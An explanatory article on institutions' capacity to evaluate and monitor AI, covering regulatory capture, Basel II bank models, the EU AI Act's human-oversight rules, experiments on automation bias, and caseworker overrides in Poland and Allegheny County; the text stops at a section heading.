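# Institutional Capacity for Evaluating and Monitoring AI

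## What overseeing AI requires of an institution

Institutional capacity for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means the staff, expertise, money, tools, access and legal power that an institution needs to carry out its oversight mandate. A county welfare office that uses a risk score needs caseworkers who can tell when the score is wrong. A government laboratory that tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time) needs engineers, computing power and some arrangement with the companies that build the models. In both places, a rule about AI has an effect only if somebody can see the system, test it, interpret the results and act on them.

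### Evaluation, monitoring and oversight in name only

Evaluation means testing an AI system at a given time to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred face recognition systems and reported that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Monitoring means continuing to observe how AI is developed and used, including recording and investigating incidents. An agency would be monitoring face recognition if it repeated those tests on every new version of the software and kept a file of wrongful identifications.

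Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, make nearly the same distinction, although they call the one-off exercise measurement. They also explain that a single test becomes outdated because vendors keep adding photographs and adjusting their software, so a system that met a standard last year may not meet it today. An institution can buy an evaluation as a project, but monitoring requires permanent staff and a steady supply of information, and paperwork from companies is a poor substitute for either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem with the European Union's AI Act, under which providers can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments through periodic reports. Those reports may tell a regulator little about how AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) behave in practice.

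Effective oversight improves outcomes because it detects problems and can change what happens. Nominal oversight exists in law or procedure, but the people doing it lack the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which a person formally reviews an algorithm's outputs but lacks the capacity and authority to contest them. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both have a statute, an office and reports.

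### The chain of capacities

An institution can oversee an AI system only if it has access to the system, the ability to test it, the expertise to interpret the results, and the authority to act on them. It also needs follow-through, meaning that somebody does act and the action reaches the system in use.

Access ranges from a model's outputs alone to its internals, its training records and the company's data. Lack of access can keep oversight from starting. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines models that companies use only internally, which don't generate the user reports, outside research and scrutiny from competitors that public products do. A regulator can compel information only from a developer that the law covers. Coverage depends on training compute, capabilities and uses, but the regulator cannot compel a developer to disclose these until it has established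 that the law applies. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has no registration requirement that would solve this problem.

Access to AI systems is of little use to an institution that has no way to test them. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the techniques then available, and found duties that nobody knew how to check. A wide range of risks had no evaluation, and researchers were unsure how well the existing evaluations measured what they were meant to. Both the EU and the US at the time required developers to report on the training of very large models, but there was no way to verify whether a company was training one.

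An institution also needs staff who can interpret test results. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), the national authorities that supervise AI systems under the EU AI Act have limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment, depending on the country. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that hiring a few well-informed officials would not be enough. It borrows a distinction from the sociology of science between interactional expertise, which lets a person talk credibly with specialists, and contributory expertise, which lets a person do the specialists' work. On its account, AI governance relies on interactional expertise, which starts to fall short as systems grow more capable and more opaque.

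Enforcement authority is the legal power to compel information or access, order changes and impose penalties. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act, for example, provides little of it. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the Act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. An official who found a serious defect could advise the company and publicize the problem, but the company could ignore both without penalty.

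Failures of follow-through are harder to notice. Whittlestone and Clark say that if their own proposal fails, it will probably be because a government sets up a measurement body that is never properly connected to the people who make the decisions. Its findings may then be correct but have no effect on those decisions.

It follows that more money for a strong link buys nothing while another link is missing. Doubling the testing staff of an agency that cannot see the models leaves it with twice as many idle testers. For any particular case, then, the useful thing is to find the break, and five questions do that:

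1. Who could see the system, and how much of it?
2. Who could test it, and with what tools?
3. Who could understand the results without leaning on the developer's own explanation?
4. Who had the power to order a change?
5. What changed afterwards?

### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

Most of these breaks result from information asymmetry, in which the overseen party knows much more about the system than the overseer does. The usual remedy is disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes, as a minimum for AI, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. Without this, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It also concedes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often miss important capabilities. Disclosure is therefore only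 a partial remedy, since it gives overseers facts they lack but does much less to help them interpret or check those facts.

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, classifies capture by mechanism. Material capture works through campaign donations and the movement of people between jobs in the agency and the industry. In cultural capture, officials identify with industry people, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. In information capture, companies overwhelm the regulator with complex material or hand over only a favourable selection, and an agency with no independent means of checking ends up basing its decisions on the industry's evidence.

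Information capture matters most for AI because it results directly from companies knowing more than regulators, and it can happen without anyone behaving badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly on the grounds that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the expertise that firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest.

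Evidence on the "revolving door" between regulators and industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year of office. Regulatory capture also varies in severity. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without regulation, while weak capture significantly reduces the public benefit of regulation but may still be better than no regulation.

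### Basel II: models that supervisors approved and could not check

Bank regulators faced a version of this problem before modern AI. The Basel accords are international rules on how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. The first accord, adopted in 1988, sorted loans and other assets into a few broad categories, each with a flat capital requirement. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks use their own statistical models, once a supervisor had approved them, to estimate the risk of their loans. A lower estimate of risk meant a lower capital requirement, so banks had a reason to prefer low estimates.

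The supervisors had formal authority to inspect the models and withhold approval, and in Germany they delayed approval until they felt comfortable with a model's reliability. But many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, all needing regular recalibration and surveillance.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of the risk that the same companies would default. From 2007, the banks moved their loan portfolios in stages to the new system, which used these estimates to set capital requirements. In the same year, a company could therefore have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined the capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet count. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within the next year, but the estimates that counted were 22 to 29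 percent lower. Losses on those loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were too, which suggests that the lenders knew about the risk. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

The underestimates may have arisen without anyone falsifying a number. The estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, and the worst underestimates were on loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people have a stake in the result.

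Closer supervision might have helped. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that reported risk fell after supervisors approved a bank's models. It fell further in countries where supervisors had many such banks to oversee, and less where external auditing was strong. These are correlations from a period that includes a financial crisis. Still, honest modelling errors should not depend on how busy the supervisor is, so the pattern is hard to explain unless the capacity to check made a difference.

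Bank regulators learned a similar lesson late. *Basel III C*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), describes an exercise in which the Basel Committee gave 15 banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. After the financial crisis, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, increased its number of quantitative economists from 31 to 53 and began building its own models to check the banks' results. An anonymous Treasury official called the effort a waste of time, partly because government modellers lacked the experience of their private-sector counterparts.

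The German loan records came from the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, so a public institution had the data all along. But the supervisors lacked the means to turn those records into a finding while the models were up for approval. Engin and colleagues treat Basel II as a precedent for AI rules that a company can satisfy while the regulator remains unable to verify anything. AI oversight is, if anything, harder, because loan defaults occur within a few years and are counted, whereas a capability that an evaluation missed may leave no such record.

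### The proposal to build measurement inside government

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2021 that governments should build this capacity themselves. They said governments already used inflation figures to guide economic policy, but for AI relied on occasionally convening experts, a slow and haphazard approach. They proposed permanent infrastructure to test deployed systems for bias and robustness, track research through publications and benchmarks, and monitor who controlled the talent, data and computing power. Outside contractors could do some of the work, but government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, partly to develop staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments.

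In their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine commercially available systems with no more information than an ordinary customer could get. They expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. Customer-level access would not be enough to test models before release or to evaluate models that a company never releases.

They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to address, surprises would lead to hurried and ill-informed laws, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests. An AI company's employee co-wrote the paper that gave this last warning, which suggests that the relevant knowledge was already in the industry.

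Three years later, Reuel and colleagues returned to the argument but focused more on people than on information. A regulator needs technical staff to set priorities, turn them into verifiable requirements, and enforce those requirements against companies that can contest every technical claim. Such staff were scarce. In the 2017 American figures they cite, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65 percent into the private sector. Regulators can delegate work to outside auditors and standards bodies, and people in other industries have long disputed whether public or private auditors do it better. In 2024, though, there were few AI auditors to hire, and the standards bodies drew most of their experts from the companies that the standards would bind.

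### Grading an oversight body

Prabhakar and colleagues turn these requirements into a framework that grades national AI policies from 1 to 5. Four of its items concern the institutions that carry out a policy.

| What the framework grades | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated oversight body | No body with responsibility for AI | A body with an unclear, limited or overlapping mandate | A dedicated body whose primary mandate covers all major policy areas |
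| Independence and authority | No specified independence or distinct legal authority | Some independence; limited or unclear powers | Strong statutory independence; powers to make rules, investigate and enforce |
| Resources and expertise | No mention of either | Some resources, too few for the mandate; general references to expertise | Substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding; mandatory high-level expertise; plans for recruitment, retention and training |
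| Coordination between agencies | No mention | Informal or occasional meetings | Permanent arrangements with leadership, resources and protocols for sharing information |

The resources row is the most useful, because it distinguishes a promise of expertise from funding that a later budget cannot easily cut. But the scheme grades documents, and Prabhakar and colleagues say it does not estimate enforcement success. A body could therefore earn a 5 in every row and still provide only nominal oversight. None of the four items records whether the body has ever examined a system, or what happened when it did.

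### Three views of what is missing

People who agree that AI oversight is weak disagree about which shortage comes first. Reuel and colleagues make the fullest case that it is the shortage of expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* supports this by reporting a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government, which cannot compete on pay. On this view, an institution with good technical staff should achieve a fair amount even with modest legal powers.

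Others think power is the most important requirement. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes regulators who would not benefit from more staff, because they aren't allowed to ask the questions that matter. Political will is also necessary, since power does little if officials are afraid to use it. If this view is right, there should be expert bodies whose findings of real problems lead to no action.

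Some argue that building expertise itself invites capture. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so a regulator that wants to learn has to hire or borrow staff from those companies, or stay on good terms with them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) discusses this risk for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research how to test them. It suggests that an institute can work with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating, but it also sees benefits in keeping expertise and regulatory power in one place. Von Knebel accepts that the tension is unavoidable but adds that poorly resourced regulators are the easiest to capture, since they depend on the industry for information and sometimes for staff. Hiring an engineer from an AI company might therefore make an agency more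 independent or less. Much depends on whether the agency could do its job without the company's goodwill. The clearest evidence that it could is a finding the company did not want, followed by a change the company would not otherwise have made.

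## The legal duty of human oversight and experiments that test it

Often, one employee oversees an AI system by reading its recommendations and deciding whether to follow them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific, listing what the person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to understand and do. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes AI for hiring and lending.

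### What the law asks of providers, deployers and overseers

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys the program is a deployer. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

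- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

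A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 gives the overseers themselves no duties. It also does not specify how many errors they should catch or how many correct outputs they may reverse.

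According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities. But deployers remain free to organize their own resources, so an employer, for example, decides how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour.

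*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this division of labour for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. An employer that gives reviewers ten seconds per application can cause automation bias no matter how carefully the provider worded its warnings.

Compliance is also difficult to test. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but it is much less obvious how to check that somebody "remains aware" of a bias. European standards bodies are working on this, and in August 2026 DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft standard on human oversight for two months of public comment. The draft, part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overloaded overseers, and on systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

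### The delay to December 2027

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The main reasons the regulation gives are both shortages of institutional capacity, since the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities meant to supervise the rules.

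The rules are more lenient for older systems. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it never significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A welfare agency could use a risk score for more than three years from now before the law requires anyone to make human oversight of it possible.

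### Green's case against relying on human reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that duties of this kind, though meant to protect people, can make matters worse. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other materials from around the world on human oversight of public-sector algorithms and sorted them by what they require.

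Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. These rules miss most of the controversial cases, because in courts and child welfare offices a person already makes the final decision. They are also easy to evade, because adding even a token reviewer technically exempts a decision. Fourteen documents emphasize the reviewer's discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word.

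Green's first objection is empirical. Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine doesn't alert them, and to follow incorrect advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London supervising a live face recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from the algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but often by detaining people whom the algorithm recommended for release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent disagreement with an algorithm is therefore not evidence of good oversight. Green does cite one contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

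The second objection is that reviewers who cannot do what the policy expects still give agencies a false sense of security and a reason to adopt a tool they might otherwise have rejected. Green gives examples of people using human oversight to justify such tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges kept their discretion. Northpointe, the developer of one of these scores, acknowledged that its algorithm could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. When a bad decision comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved it.

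The court rulings are good evidence that discretion served as a justification for allowing the scores, but the courts might have found another reason without it. Green was writing about the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, not the final law. In the Act, oversight is one of several safeguards and is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. This weakens the criticism that the law relies on reviewers alone, but the Act still leaves the remaining risks to a reviewer who may be unable to catch them.

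Green would keep humans involved but require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could review and reject the justification. This would reverse the burden of proof, because the agency would have to show that its reviewers improve decisions, whereas Article 14 requires a provider to make oversight possible.

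### Conditions for effective oversight

Green's second objection loses much of its force wherever reviewers can in fact do the job, so it matters what that would take. Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarize. A reviewer is effective if and only if all four hold:

- Causal power: the reviewer has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
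- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough to recognize the risk and deal with it.
- Self-control: the reviewer is in charge of their own actions, and is not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer is motivated to do the job properly.

This turns a general doubt about human oversight into specific things an inspector could check. The London officers lacked epistemic access because they did not know how often the matches were wrong. The judges had ample causal power, but that did not make their overrides good.

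The AI Act does not cover all of these conditions well. Article 14 mostly addresses causal power, through override functions and stop buttons, and epistemic access, through information about the system's limits. Its warning about automation bias may help a little with self-control. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses whether the reviewer has any reason to care about the result, although a deployer could interpret "necessary support" broadly enough to include this.

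Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked on the same problem at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

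The framework separates the task from the work of overseeing it. In one of its examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Oversight of that task happens at three levels:

- In real time, the radiologist rejects a wrong output for a particular patient.
- At the systemic level, a developer or safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, such as declining accuracy, and has the tool retrained or redesigned.
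- At the compliance level, an official enforces legal and contractual requirements, for instance by ordering the hospital to retrain the tool.

A tool that misses slightly more bleeds in women than in men may look fine to the radiologist in every individual case, and only someone with the aggregate figures could notice the problem. This supports Green's view that institutions should carry more of the burden, though Gaube and colleagues put more weight on monitoring after adoption, and Green on approval beforehand.

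Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These were planning exercises and did not measure whether oversight improved. The hiring exercise did reveal a problem, since two people held the oversight role and each might have left the responsibility to the other. Article 14's two-person check for biometric matches could have the same problem unless the two reviewers work separately.

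### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has tested whether human reviewers correct a biased system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first collected data on 500 people in a laboratory. A work task measured how much effort each person made, and a trust game, in which players can repay or exploit another player's trust, measured how trustworthy they were. The researchers then trained two recommendation systems on these data, a "generic" one optimized for accuracy and a "fair" one optimized to protect against bias by gender and nationality.

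They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without a recommendation from one of the systems. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. The generic system favoured men and Germans, and its advice shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own biases still affected the results.

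The Commission has described these findings in two different ways. In March 2024 the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In January 2025 the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasized that they were just as likely to follow advice from either system. Both descriptions can be true if the professionals seldom followed either system and followed each about equally often. But they cannot have ignored the advice altogether, because the generic system changed the outcome. The more worrying result for Article 14 is that the professionals did not follow the biased system any less than the other.

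The participants who volunteered for interviews afterwards generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging the organization's norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the professionals had causal power because they made the final choice, but the interviews cast doubt on whether their intentions fitted the job of preventing discrimination.

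The experiment covered only two countries and two kinds of decision, and the systems learned from laboratory tasks, not from the records of a real employer or bank. Participants found the set-up relevant to their work but objected to some of the candidate characteristics, their weights and the format of the recommendations. The experiment also compared kinds of advice, so it cannot show whether the same professionals would have done better with more time or training. Still, its 1,411 participants were working professionals of the kind a deployer would appoint as overseers, which makes it a much better test than one conducted on students.

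### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make decisions worse overall. Suppose that a system chooses between two options and errs at rate *e*. Reviewers correct a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors left after review are those that the reviewers missed plus those that they introduced:

errors after review = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

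This is lower than *e* only when *e* × *h* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Human review can raise a system's error rate even when reviewers rarely overturn correct outputs. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and its reviewers correct 40 percent of the errors but wrongly overturn 3 percent of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors, of which the reviewers fix 200 and miss 300. They also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct outputs, which brings the total to 585 errors, or 5.85 percent. The false alarm rate is only 3 percent, but it applies to 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

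| Case | System's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*h*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| Worse system, same reviewers | 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% |
| Better system, same reviewers | 1% | 40% | 3% | 3.57% |
| More suspicious reviewers | 5% | 60% | 6% | 7.7% |
| Better-informed reviewers | 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |

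The same reviewers who lower the error rate of a poor system raise that of a good one, more than tripling it when the system errs in only 1 percent of cases. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the old review procedure could therefore lose most of the improvement in accuracy.

Suspicion alone does not help either. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must distinguish signs of trouble from everything else. Here *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, and a reviewer who only becomes more distrustful raises both. In the table, the more suspicious reviewers catch 50% more errors than before, but the final error rate is higher.

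In the worst case, reviewers cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Then *h* equals *f*, and review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. If reviewers overturned a random tenth of the outputs of the system with a 5 percent error rate, the error rate would rise to 14 percent. The Joint Research Centre's finding is close to this case, because the professionals followed a biased system as often as a fair one. It doesn't establish that *h* equals *f*, since the researchers compared two whole systems, not correct and incorrect outputs of the same one.

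Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the starting example, reviewers made 485 overrides, of which 200, or 41 percent, were right. An agency's override rate alone does not show whether its reviewers meet this condition, because another office could also override 485 recommendations in 10,000 and be right about 400 of them.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. If the errors that reviewers catch do on average more than 1.43 times as much harm as the ones they introduce, review is worth having even in the starting example. An agency might reasonably accept some extra paperwork errors in exchange for fewer wrongful arrests, but it should be able to say which errors its reviewers are meant to prevent.

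### Time, information, training and protection for dissent

The two rates depend heavily on reviewers' working conditions, most of which cost the deployer money. Time is the clearest example. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in 2025 in which small groups from computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answers to which the AI tended to give too many points.

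The workshops had only about a dozen participants and collected experiences and design ideas without measuring how many errors people caught. But they suggest that an agency short of staff should direct its reviewers to the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. In the formula, this raises *e* among the reviewed cases, which makes a given *h* and *f* more useful. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Giving reviewers longer shifts would therefore be a poor substitute for giving them fewer cases.

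Information has the best chance of both raising *h* and lowering *f*, because it helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. It has to add something that the machine's recommendation does not already contain, such as a case file, an outside benchmark or the results of past decisions. Explanations of how the system reached its output are less reliable, and Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations do not guarantee understanding. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, which would at least let a recruiter find out that most of their overrides were mistakes.

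Another possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. This stops them from copying the machine and gives the agency two independent opinions. It does not settle which opinion to believe when they differ, so *f* could rise along with *h* if reviewers always preferred their own. Gaudeul and colleagues instead tested replacing the biased system with a fair one. This reduced gender bias by improving the advice, but reviewers became no better at spotting bad advice. Kaya and Bogers (2026) observe that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce.

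Training can help if it teaches reviewers where a particular system fails. A general warning about automation bias may only make them more suspicious, with the result shown in the fourth row of the table. EU law formerly required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The 2026 regulation requires only that they take measures to support AI literacy, and expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains, and will apply with the other high-risk rules.

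Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. If recruiters have to justify to a manager only the decisions where they override it, following it is the safe choice, and *h* falls. Clear rules on when to override would help, as would a standard way to record the reasons, which Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, but it includes no protection for those whose overrides slow down the work.

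But protected reviewers also need feedback on their decisions. Judges are highly independent, and in the American jurisdictions that Green describes, they often used that independence to make worse decisions. To find out whether its own reviewers do better, an agency has to recheck samples of both the outputs they accepted and those they overturned, once enough time has passed to tell which decisions were right. In hiring, for example, it may take a year to judge a new employee's work. By then, an employer that keeps the system's logs only for the six-month minimum in Article 26 could have deleted them.

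## Caseworkers and risk scores in Poland and Allegheny County

Poland's job centres and the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the most detailed evidence on human reviewers. Both used software to score real people for years and let staff overrule it. Staff hardly ever did so in Poland, at least on the record, but often did in Allegheny County.

### How Poland profiled the unemployed

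In 2014, Poland's public employment service, which runs job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, began using software to sort everyone registered as unemployed into three groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how officials promoted the software as an objective replacement for the "subjective" assessments of front-line staff.

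The software used 24 pieces of information. It took eight from the job centre's records, including age, sex, disability and length of unemployment. A counsellor collected the rest in an interview, asking open questions and picking the closest match from a list of answers that the unemployed person could not see. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. From the points, the software calculated the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and then assigned a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from 2019, gives the approximate share of people in each:

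- Profile I (2 to 5 percent) was for people likely to find work quickly. They needed little attention but could still apply for some help, such as money to start a business.
- Profile II (two thirds) was for people who lacked skills or education but seemed promising. They could apply for the widest range of help.
- Profile III (around 30 percent) was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. They could not use the regular programmes, and job centres seldom ran the special ones meant for them.

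Nobody could appeal against a profile, and some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know which one they had.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

According to the government's memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, on the bill that ended profiling, the counsellor who conducted the interview took the final decision. But labour ministry figures from 2015, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, show that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58 percent of cases. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it but seldom did.

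According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reason was that staff were too busy to look closely at each case, but they also worried about getting into trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The software made both problems worse. Counsellors had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted the computer's result, and the screen displayed a green warning that the system recorded all changes.

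Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014, each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Trust in the score was probably a weaker reason than lack of time. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed, although individual counsellors may have disagreed with their offices.

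The 0.58 percent also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they chose the answers that produced the score. For instance, the 22 listed reasons for having trouble finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor entered a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" if employers only objected to the missing address, and as a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever the score. It is unclear whether this discretion helped people, since it could just as easily let a counsellor's prejudices affect the result.

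### How the Polish system ended

Changing individual profiles could not correct the scoring rules, which outsiders had to challenge. The ministry refused to disclose the rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that had requested them, then published the questions and scores. It had already studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. According to its summary of that study, the criteria led to discrimination, and people needed a way to appeal (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2016). Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in Profile III.

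In December 2016 the human rights ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016) challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal found a breach of the constitution because the government, not parliament, had determined which data the tool could use (Constitutional Tribunal, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). In a separate decision, it told parliament and the responsible minister that the law also had gaps in the procedure for assigning profiles.

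The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the system had run for five years. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the ruling, but also to the results of an evaluation in the job centres. The reason for abolishing it had little to do with whether counsellors could catch its mistakes.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. When someone reports a concern about a child to the county's welfare office, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate the family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as the law defines it, but the office has discretion over most other reports, which mainly concern neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20 for these reports, based on county records about the family.

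The first version of the tool predicted the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years if the office investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not. Staff saw the higher of the two scores, or the highest score among the children if a report involved several. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still decide against one.

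*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the tool is still in use and that its latest version is the third, from July 2019. The county has dropped the prediction of further reports and kept the prediction of removal. For the highest scores, staff now see a notice of high risk instead of the number.

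### What staff did with wrong scores

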